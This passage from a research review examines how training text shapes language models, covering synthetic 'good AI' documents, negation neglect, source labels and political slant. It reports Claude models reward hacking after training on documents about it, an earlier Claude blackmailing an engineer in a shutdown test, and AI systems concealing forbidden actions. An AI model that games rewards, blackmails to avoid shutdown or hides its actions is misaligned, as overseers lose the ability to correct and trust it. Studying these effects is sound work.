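When the researchers added the positive documents throughout training, the average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, with drops of 11 points each on the tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning. When they added the documents late in training, the average fell to 47%. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

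The lower misalignment survived further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. (An earlier draft, which used a smaller test, reported that such training returned some models to their base-model rates.) But it did not protect the models from finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, which made all four versions broadly misaligned.

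Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, that their questions are much simpler than real tasks, and that leading companies use more extensive post-training. Ordinary training can also produce similar scores. OLMo 3 7B, which was trained on none of the added documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time on the article questions.

### Objections to removing text about AI

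Other researchers have objected that removing descriptions of bad AIs from training data could backfire, even if those descriptions do harm. A model trained without any mention of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by violating the intent of a task, may be less likely to try it. But if the model discovers it during training anyway, it lacks the context to recognise the behaviour as wrong and might then draw worse conclusions about what kind of system it is. It would also be less useful for AI safety research or for advising governments on AI safety.

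Tice and colleagues don't recommend general filtering either, because adding positive documents worked better, and also filtering the data made little further difference after post-training. Many of their positive documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so they contain ideas that a filter would remove.

Some critics doubt that the content of the training data is the main problem. They argue that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, whether or not power-seeking appears in its training data. If they are right, positive documents about AI might remove the early warning signs without removing the underlying danger.

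### A weaker effect in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result with a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, another on the same amount of negative documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

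On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The difference mostly disappeared on tests that were less like the documents. In conversations, the two trained copies usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the untrained copy. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on negative documents did better than the one trained on positive ones. On agent tasks, all three copies had similar average scores.

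Both kinds of document led to improvement, which suggests that their subject mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. Training on documents about alignment failures of any sort may make the issue more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. OpenAI says such documents may also make models better at detecting tests. It calls the results preliminary and says that using more documents, or using them earlier, might have had a stronger effect.

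### Documents about Claude

Anthropic's experiments used text about a named assistant. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of synthetic documents with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks, and the other described one in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking, but neither contained examples of Claude doing it.

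Further pretraining on the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set also made a smaller model, which was later trained only to format its answers, more likely to agree with a user's stated politics, and the second made it less likely to. This shows that a description of Claude's habits can change which stances a model expresses, though the change isn't a political lean, since the side depends on the user.

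More realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to cheat by overwriting a program's tests fell to about zero, and only small differences in milder reward hacking remained. But some influence could persist undetected. In another experiment, models trained on the first set behaved normally until a new task encouraged hacking, and then sought rewards more than other models did. Although Hu and colleagues describe all this as preliminary, the work prompted *consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which warns that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make them more likely.

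In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used the same mechanism to improve behaviour. Earlier Claude models had sometimes used blackmail in a fictional test where they learned that an engineer planned to shut them down and was having an affair. The researchers think Claude's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chats, didn't cover such situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

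They therefore gave base models further pretraining on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on synthetic stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many only showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. In a separate comparison, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that strengthens rewarded behaviour.

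Stories had little effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasons and state of mind, which may have helped, and Anthropic's models were probably better able to learn from them. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. Given OpenAI's results, it would be useful to train another copy of the model on stories about badly behaved AIs and see whether it improves too.

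Reasons also mattered in conversational training. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests reduced average misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the responses included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked even better and also improved behaviour on a broader audit.

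A model can learn what Claude values without fully adopting those values. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished assistant.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from another team at Anthropic, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also found that the most direct training carried over badly. But Anthropic had used its improved methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, and Lindsey cites later incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. A large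 improvement on a blackmail test is therefore limited evidence of how an assistant will behave elsewhere.

### From descriptions of AI to editorials

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to political opinion. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why the model has certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed the tastes to a belief in affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

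Here, documents about a model's values determined which wider attitudes it learned from the same examples. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. Opinion writers usually explain their views, so an editorial might similarly supply reasons that later training connects to the assistant. But the documents in this experiment described the values as the model's own, whereas a model can learn a newspaper's case for rent control as a view that some people, such as its editors, hold.

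The two cases may have involved similar proportions of text. If Ceron and colleagues' sample of Dolma was of typical size, documents supporting environmental protection made up about 0.8% of it, close to the 1% of synthetic text that Tice and colleagues added. However, the synthetic documents repeated the same dilemmas, and the AI in them always made the same kind of choice. The environmental documents came from many authors writing about different policies, and other documents in the sample took the opposite side.

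The experiments also leave the role of the author's attitude unclear, because they mainly vary what the AI in the text does. A researcher could test this by keeping the AI's action the same and changing only whether the narrator approves of it. If a model trained on disapproving accounts of deception became more honest, it would have learned from the disapproval, whereas if it became more deceptive, the description of the deception would have influenced it more.

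Descriptions of AI could even affect a model's politics directly. Many articles and studies report that chatbots lean left. A model trained on them might learn that AI assistants give left-leaning answers, even if the writers were complaining about it. None of these experiments tests that possibility, but researchers could start by adding synthetic news reports about a right-leaning chatbot to a small model's corpus, which would take little compute.

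## Do disclaimers and source labels stop a model absorbing what a text asserts?

Writers who describe bad behaviour disapprovingly expect readers to notice the disapproval. Publishers explicitly label pages "Opinion" or "Sponsored", and fact-checkers mark claims "False", so that readers will discount what they read. A language model given such a page in a prompt can usually recognise and explain the label. But training on the page may not teach the model to discount what it says, and for factual claims it mostly doesn't.

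### Training on claims marked as false

In 2026, researchers tested this with six invented claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated a varied set of documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences to the top and bottom of every document, warning readers that the story was fabricated and not to believe it. They then finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each set of documents.

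Each copy answered 50 questions of four kinds to measure its belief in the claim. Some were designed to detect a model that was only repeating the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
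| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with the denial inside the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference, even when the researchers also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model could evidently process the warnings correctly, since it rejected most of the claims when given the same documents in a prompt. The researchers call this effect negation neglect and found it in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also tried four milder labels on a smaller Qwen model, such as calling the story fiction or giving it a 3% chance of being true, and belief still rose from 12% to over 97% each time.

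Corrections helped more. When the documents also named Noah Lyles, the real winner of the 100 metres, belief fell by more than half, though less for more plausible claims. Wording such as "Ed Sheeran did not win" worked best. The 7% in the table comes from documents stating that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is not a dentist. When asked open questions, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank, because repetition had linked his name to the job.

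An earlier experiment in *Believe It or Not* found the same weakness in Llama 3.3 70B. Disclaimers reduced belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. This suggests that labels on opinion writing may not work well, because a view such as "rent control does more harm than good" doesn't contradict basic knowledge.

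### Why the warnings fail

A model can fit the marked documents either by treating the claim as true or by learning that documents with such warnings contain the claim although it is false. For the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, the researchers pushed a model towards the second solution by also training it on 150 answers that didn't support the claim. It predicted the documents just as well as a model trained without those answers. But when the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model quickly went back to treating the claim as true. They conclude that models are biased towards solutions in which the claim is true. They call this only a partial explanation, because they don't know where the bias comes from.

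Models trained on the Harry Potter books still treat Harry Potter as fictional. This may be because a web corpus also contains plenty of text that describes him as a character, whereas the finetuning documents included no comparable text contradicting their claims. Finetuning on equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that negated it within the sentence itself reduced belief in the least plausible claims to about zero.

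Retracted scientific papers offer a real-world test. In rough early trials, models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. These results are only suggestive, because the models' training data may also have included copies from before the retraction.

Nearly all of this work tests whether models absorb facts, not attitudes. The main exception trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond that way. One Qwen model became about as misaligned as it did without the warnings, but some other models didn't. So a warning may fail to stop a model learning a habit, though a habit of giving harmful answers is quite different from a stance on an issue like rent control.

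### "The columnist argues that…"

Newspapers can mark an opinion with a heading such as "Opinion" at the top of the page, or inside the sentence, as in "the columnist argues that rent control harms tenants". Attribution inside the sentence might be better at stopping a model from absorbing the claim, because it looks more like the denials that worked, while the heading resembles the warnings that failed.

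But "argues that", unlike a denial, leaves open whether the columnist is right, so a model that had come to favour the columnist's view could still easily predict the sentence. A model can also learn a slant from text that attributes every opinion. If it was trained on reports that quote only opponents of rent control, it might answer a neutral question with "critics argue that rent control harms tenants" and never mention the policy's supporters.

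Opinion labels may also work better than the experimental warnings, because real web pages often carry the word "Opinion" but few have paragraphs explaining that they are fabricated. The researchers suspect that models haven't seen enough documents with such explanations to learn how to treat them. A small attempt to teach models this had mixed or negative results, although a larger one during pretraining might do better.

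There is little direct evidence on attribution. *gabeorosan's shortform*, a series of forum posts, reports an informal experiment in which attributing a false document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert call it false, lowered a model's belief more than a plain denial did. But the experiment tested only one claim, and gabeorosan later put most of the difference down to phrasing.

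*Believe It or Not* also reports a more careful test of whether naming sources matters. The researchers rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions and people, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and the model believed the claims just as strongly in each case. Attributing an opinion to a named columnist may therefore do little to stop a model absorbing it.

Researchers could test the effect of disclaimers and source labels directly by training three copies of a model on the same arguments about an invented policy. The arguments would appear as bare assertions in the first copy's training data, under an "Opinion" heading in the second's, and with every judgement attributed to a columnist in the third's. They would then ask all three copies about the policy without mentioning columnists.

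### Learning which sources are reliable

Models can learn to take more from one source than another if the training data shows them which is reliable. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people random strings of letters as aliases. Short "definitions" linked each alias to a person, and each began with one of two tags, also random strings.

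Researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag were always right. If one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, separate questions and answers in the training data described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag were always wrong. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but without questions and answers. Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the first tag. The second round of training gave no evidence about which tag was reliable, so the model must have learned this in the first.

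The effect was small, and it disappeared when the tags didn't predict which definitions were right. On direct questions about who an alias was, definitions with a new tag had more influence than those with the reliable tag. The model may therefore have learned to give less weight to the unreliable tag more than to give extra weight to the reliable one.

It is unclear how this would carry over to opinions. In the experiment, a source was reliable if its statements helped the model predict other training text. Whether rent control is "a helpful tool" has no agreed answer, but a columnist's opinions could still help the model predict other writers' opinions. A columnist who agreed with most of the corpus would then look reliable, and one with unusual views would not. Learning from source reliability could therefore strengthen the majority's stance in the model instead of keeping the model from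 adopting any stance.

### One editorial with its address attached

A label can also record where a text came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text, a method they call MeCo. They calculate the penalty for wrong predictions only on the page's text, so the model can use the domain as context but isn't trained to predict it.

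Without a source label on The Press Democrat's editorial against Proposition 21, a model must infer the newspaper's position from the preceding text. If the newspaper's address comes first, the model can learn P(text | source), the probability of the text given its source. If 90% of editorials from this address oppose rent control and 90% from another address support it, the model can predict opposition after the first address and support after the second, without changing its predictions for writers in general.

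But users rarely put a newspaper's web address before a question, and a model that saw an address on every training page has had no practice without one. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with an address on every page, then tested it without addresses. It averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model trained normally. They therefore removed the addresses for the last tenth of training, which raised the score to 56.7%. A normally trained model needed 50% more text to do as well. Mixing in unlabelled pages throughout training also helped, but slightly less (56.4%).

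The unlabelled pages make the model usable, but they also teach it a default. If the Press Democrat editorial is one of them, no label ties its stance to the newspaper. A simple formula shows what is at stake:

default = λ × (stance of labelled text) + (1 − λ) × (stance of unlabelled text)

Here λ is the degree to which stances in labelled text leak into the model's default answers. Suppose 80% of labelled editorials oppose rent control and unlabelled ones are evenly split. With no leakage (λ = 0), the model opposes rent control half the time by default. With complete leakage (λ = 1), it does so 80% of the time, and with λ = 0.5, 65% of the time. A developer who wanted a neutral default would want a low λ and would also choose the unlabelled pages carefully.

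Gao and colleagues found that web addresses affect what a model writes. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's text less toxic. On one test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But replacing the addresses with random strings during training improved the average score just as much, so the main benefit seems to come from showing which pages belong together. A label might therefore help a model keep a newspaper's stance separate even if it reveals nothing about the newspaper's politics, though the study didn't measure leakage of stance or examine what happens after post-training.

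Other evidence shows that leakage can be severe. The standard method in *Believe It or Not* started every false document with the same short tag and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages without it. The model learned to bring up the false claims less often in unrelated conversations, but it still treated them as true when asked about them directly without the tag, so λ in the formula was close to 1. The ordinary pages probably contained little about these claims, so they didn't train the model to answer differently when the tag was absent. A corpus with editorials on both sides of rent control would provide that training.

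### Labels for tone, habits and tastes

CTRL, a language model from 2019, was trained on text that began with codes for its source. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used tags to mark undesirable text instead of deleting it. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence in the corpus, based on a classifier's toxicity rating. They then pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the tagged text and had it write after a "good" tag. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a normally trained model. Using the tags throughout pretraining also worked much better than introducing them in finetuning.

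Insults express attitudes, so this experiment bears more directly on stance than a test of general knowledge does. However, the "good" tag was present whenever the model wrote, so the experiment shows only that a supplied label can control a model's tone. It doesn't show that labels keep an attitude out of what the model writes when no label is given.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish training examples and left the French ones unchanged, the resulting model reliably answered in French when given no instruction. Here λ was close to zero, and the unlabelled examples determined the model's default language.

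A name can also suppress a habit if the model already connects the two. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then trained it on capitalised Spanish. Labelling these examples "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish in the model's default responses about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing capitals. This is the closest evidence on bylines, and it suggests that a columnist's name would work best if the model already knew the columnist's views.

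The label also has to describe the trait it is meant to keep the model from absorbing. Another of their datasets consisted of unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it made models somewhat misaligned in general. Labelling the examples "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented the misalignment, but the models still expressed the odd tastes when the label was absent. The label "Opinion" might fail in a similar way because it names a genre and not a position. A label that states the position, such as "Editorial opposing rent control", would have a better chance.

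Tan and colleagues suggest that a good label works by making the text less surprising. If the label already makes Spanish words likely, the penalty for each one is small, so training does little to change the model's general habits. This could also explain why warnings fail, because "this story is false" barely helps a model predict that the story will be about Ed Sheeran winning a race.

Two other results fit this explanation. In a short unpublished test, the researchers who discovered negation neglect put a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message and didn't train the model to write that paragraph. Training on the document that followed then produced no belief in the claim. In a larger experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before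 each document stating its fact. The model learned to act on new facts placed in the tag. It did so on 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, whereas models trained on a single false fact without such a tag lost that ability.

However, stating the content in advance isn't always enough. Some of the disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* summarised the false story and still had little effect on whether models believed plausible claims. An instruction to pretend that the story was true did prevent belief in chat format, but it worked less well in ordinary documents, which are closer to what a model reads in pretraining. Tan and colleagues also found that some prompts about writing code brought back misalignment that their labels had suppressed.

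For attitudes, the best-supported labels are instructions that describe a habit during finetuning, followed by toxicity tags in pretraining. Neither has been shown to keep a political stance out of a model's default behaviour. The evidence for using web addresses as labels mostly concerns quality and toxicity, the evidence for reliability tags concerns facts, and general warnings fail even for facts. A developer who wanted to keep the Press Democrat's stance out of a model's default behaviour would do best to label the editorial with its position and leave more balanced text on rent control unlabelled. The developer would first have to decide which parts of the editorial express a position.

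## Can facts be told apart from the attitudes they are presented with?

A developer who wanted to keep an editorial's facts but drop its position could easily spot explicit verdicts, such as "This policy was a mistake", and delete them without losing information about what the policy did. Other attitudes are harder to remove because they are part of how the writer reports the facts.

A loaded word refers to the same thing as a neutral one but adds approval or disapproval, as when a writer calls a policy a "scheme". Some words both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", or "reform", which means a change but suggests an improvement. A verb can include a causal claim, as in "the cap drove landlords out". Writers also choose which true facts to mention.

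In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide such techniques more finely, into 38 kinds, and point out that the order of points also matters. "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same sentence with the two points swapped.

### One passage, rewritten four times

The passage below is about an invented town. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

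| What the rewrite removes | Passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Millbrook's rent cap was a mistake. In 2021 the council slapped a reckless 3% limit on annual rent increases, and the scheme drove 400 flats off the rental market within two years. |
| The open verdict | In 2021 Millbrook council slapped a reckless 3% limit on annual rent increases, and the scheme drove 400 flats off the rental market within two years. |
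| Loaded words | In 2021 Millbrook council set a reckless 3% limit on annual rent increases, and the policy drove 400 flats off the rental market within two years. |
| The word that describes and evaluates | In 2021 Millbrook council set a 3% limit on annual rent increases without forecasting its effects, and the policy drove 400 flats off the rental market within two years. |
| The claim about cause | In 2021 Millbrook council set a 3% limit on annual rent increases without forecasting its effects. Two years later, the town had 400 fewer rental flats. |

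A supporter of the cap could hardly object to any single word in the last version, but it still reads as a case against the cap. If other facts were also true, an equally neutral passage could say that the council set the limit after 9,000 tenants signed a petition, and that two years later the number of tenants moving out because of rent increases had halved. Someone who read only one of these passages would get a one-sided view, as would someone who read only one of the two California editorials on Proposition 21.

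Combining the passages would help, but the writer would still have to decide which fact comes first and whether to add others, such as what happened to rents in nearby towns. Rewording a passage can't fix its selection of facts, because the missing facts aren't in it.

If the cap really did reduce the number of rental flats, the last version leaves out the most important fact in the original by removing the claim about cause. It also doesn't fully remove the suggestion that the cap was responsible, since readers tend to assume that events in neighbouring sentences are connected.

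### Can "cruel" be split in two?

"Reckless" was the hardest word to replace because it doesn't mean the same as "without a forecast." A council could skip the forecast for a trivial change without being reckless, or commission one and recklessly ignore it. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate "thick," and they disagree about whether the description and the evaluation are separate parts of the meaning.

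The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that facts could be told apart from the attitudes they are presented with. He argued that we can say someone "was caused to suffer deeply" and add that there was nothing wrong in it. On this view, an editor could replace "cruel" with a neutral description and lose only the condemnation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Simon Blackburn holds that there are no thick concepts, only loaded words that people commonly use to evaluate.

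In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2004) replies that Hare's description picks out the wrong acts. Surgeons caused great pain before anaesthesia, but they weren't normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" is itself partly evaluative, and concludes that nobody can say what the descriptive part of "cruel" is without using "cruel" or a synonym.

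This doesn't settle the dispute. "Selfish", for example, might mean "bad because of some particular way of putting oneself first", with the context determining which ways count. The description and the evaluation would then be distinct, even though no neutral phrase covers exactly the selfish acts. Whichever side is right, a program that replaces thick words with neutral phrases will sometimes change what the text reports. The loss of meaning is small for "reform", which "change" can usually replace, and larger for "cruel".

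Putnam's view also allows a model to use a thick word correctly without adopting the attitude it conveys. He says a competent speaker has to be able to take up the relevant point of view, at least in imagination, but someone can know an act is cruel and not be moved to avoid it. Similarly, a model might need to represent disapproval to use "cruel" well and still not express it by default.

### Loaded words and verdicts of "true" or "false"

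If models kept facts and attitudes fully apart, a loaded word wouldn't change whether they judged a claim to be true. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 930 pairs of German claims. The claims in each pair differed in one word or phrase, such as "social contributions" and "mandatory contributions". Two annotators had agreed that both claims stated the same fact. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, labelled each claim true or false.

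All six models were more likely to answer "false" when the new word was judgemental, meaning that it expressed an opinion. After adjusting for each model's verdict on the original claim, the researchers' estimates imply that if a claim had a 50% chance of being judged "true" with a neutral replacement, a judgemental one would reduce that chance to between 11% and 35%, depending on the model.

Whether the new word leaned left or right mattered much less. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick were somewhat more likely to accept left-leaning wording. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to favour left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. The other three models showed no significant political preference. An instruction to evaluate claims objectively didn't remove the effect of judgemental words, and it made Llama 3.3 favour right-leaning wording on economic claims.

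The political result may understate the models' bias. The annotators often disagreed about which way a word leaned (their agreement was 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and errors in their labels would make any real effect look smaller.

The result for judgemental words is clearer, but it has more than one explanation. One swap in the dataset replaces "climate protection" with "eco-dictatorship". When a model answers "false" to such a claim, it may be responding to the label rather than the fact, and a one-word answer can't show which. Jakob and colleagues suggest instead that emotionally loaded language is rarer in reliable texts. If so, the models have learned to treat tone as evidence about truth. That is reasonable on average, but it makes them more likely to classify a true claim as false when it appears in an angry column.

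### Did training on facts teach a political lean?

An older result seemed to show an influence in the other direction, from facts to attitudes. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets covering subjects such as science and everyday facts, and three sizes of the Pythia base model. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The 12 results aren't independent, however, because every reward model was built on Pythia and scored the same pairs.

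The researchers ruled out the simplest explanation for the lean, political content in the training data, by removing the little they found. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones merely shared a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model based on short word sequences reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, so style probably doesn't explain most of it.

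The models may prefer left-leaning statements because these are more often consistent with established facts, as one might expect on climate change. But this preference was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and on taxes and the death penalty the models preferred right-leaning statements. The preference could also arise because GPT-3.5, which wrote the test statements, made the left-leaning ones sound more factual.

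Later work offers two more explanations. One is that the lean was already in the base model, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues instead that training a model to be harmless and honest inevitably makes it lean left, in which case truthfulness would be part of the cause. A useful check would be to train the same base models on preferences unrelated to truth or politics, such as favouring sentences that mention a colour. If those reward models also leaned left, training on truth wouldn't be the cause.

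### Sentiment and truth inside a network

Researchers have also looked for facts and attitudes in models' hidden states, where Tam found a direction that separates the two American parties. Sentiment was fairly easy to find. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several methods produced nearly the same direction for it. Even a version derived from just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives gave sensible scores to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

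The representation of truth is more complicated. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, notes that a linear readout can separate true statements from false ones, but also cites a 2024 finding that the information occupies several dimensions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements varies with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that surrounding sentences often changed a statement's truth score even when they had no bearing on whether it was true.

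Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two kinds of direction. Measuring the angle between them wouldn't reveal much, because almost any two directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are close to perpendicular. The PolBiX pairs would make a better test. Let h be the hidden state after a neutral claim, h′ the hidden state after its loaded twin, and t the truth direction. The loaded word then changes the truth score by

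(h′ − h) · t

If the average change in the score is near zero, the model's internal estimate of truth doesn't depend on tone, and the "false" verdicts come from a later step. If the score falls, tone and truth are already mixed in the representation.

Neither kind of direction would detect a slanted choice of facts. Both neutral passages about Millbrook are true, and a text can favour one side without using any negative words.

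### Accurate summaries that shift opinions

Facts can influence people even when presented without explicit judgments. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read summaries from Wikipedia or one of three kinds written by GPT-4o. For the default summaries, they told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two kinds, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from.

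Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the participants' opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
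| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference.

The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. The overall result for the default summaries is therefore less secure than the results for the other two kinds. It also depends on using Wikipedia as the baseline, and Wikipedia may have its own slant.

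The experiment doesn't show whether the wording or the choice of facts influenced readers, because the summaries could differ in both. The choice of facts may matter more than usual in AI summaries if people remember their contents well. A companion study, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that people recalled more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving one group the same facts in different words and another group different facts in equally neutral words.

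### Which attitudes an editor can remove

An editor can delete explicit verdicts without losing facts, and can replace most loaded words. Replacing thick words usually loses some meaning. Claims about cause can be true, so the editor has to check them before deciding whether to keep them. The editor can't remove the choice of facts, since every passage leaves something out.

A slanted selection may show up only when someone compares texts. Phan and colleagues asked models to write for and against 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity by blaming the religion and its institutions for various harms, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and blamed extremist movements and "patriarchal interpretations". Either answer might look reasonable on its own. On a scale where 100% means that a judge model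 found no difference in treatment, the best commercial model scored 47.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%.

But equal treatment isn't always accurate. If the evidence against one policy is stronger than the evidence against its counterpart, honest answers about the two should differ. An editor would have to know the evidence on both to tell a slanted selection from a fair one.

The same difficulty affects training. If a model learns about Millbrook from a thousand neutrally worded articles that all mention the lost flats but never the tenants who stayed, it will probably talk about the flats when a user asks what the rent cap did. Its default answer will then favour one side, even though it has learned only facts.

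## Can the attitudes be removed while the facts are kept?

No method is likely to remove every attitude from a corpus, because even neutrally worded text can favour one side through the facts it includes. But a developer might still weaken a model's lean. To tell whether a method works, the developer has to measure how many factual questions the model answers correctly and what stance it takes by default, both before and after the change. The number of correct answers should stay the same, and the default stance should move towards a target the developer chose in advance.

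Suppose a model answers 80% of factual questions about rent control correctly. When users ask about the policy without requesting a viewpoint, 70% of its answers oppose rent control and 10% support it, a lean of 60 points against. The target is a lean of zero. A method could have any of four results (the figures are invented):

| | Lean moves close to zero | Lean barely moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts kept** | 79% correct, lean of 5 points | 80% correct, lean of 57 points |
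| **Facts lost** | 45% correct, lean of 5 points | 50% correct, lean of 58 points |

A method succeeds only if it removes the attitude and keeps the facts. Deleting every article about rent control might stop the model from arguing against the policy, but only because the model would know little about it. Deleting only the insults might keep the facts but leave the model opposed to the policy, if that opposition came from the articles' choice of facts.

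The factual questions need to cover facts that are awkward for each side, because otherwise a method could pass by replacing one slanted selection of facts with another. No published study seems to report both measurements for political stance, so most of the evidence covers only one of them or concerns related traits such as toxicity and stereotyping.

### Deleting slanted documents

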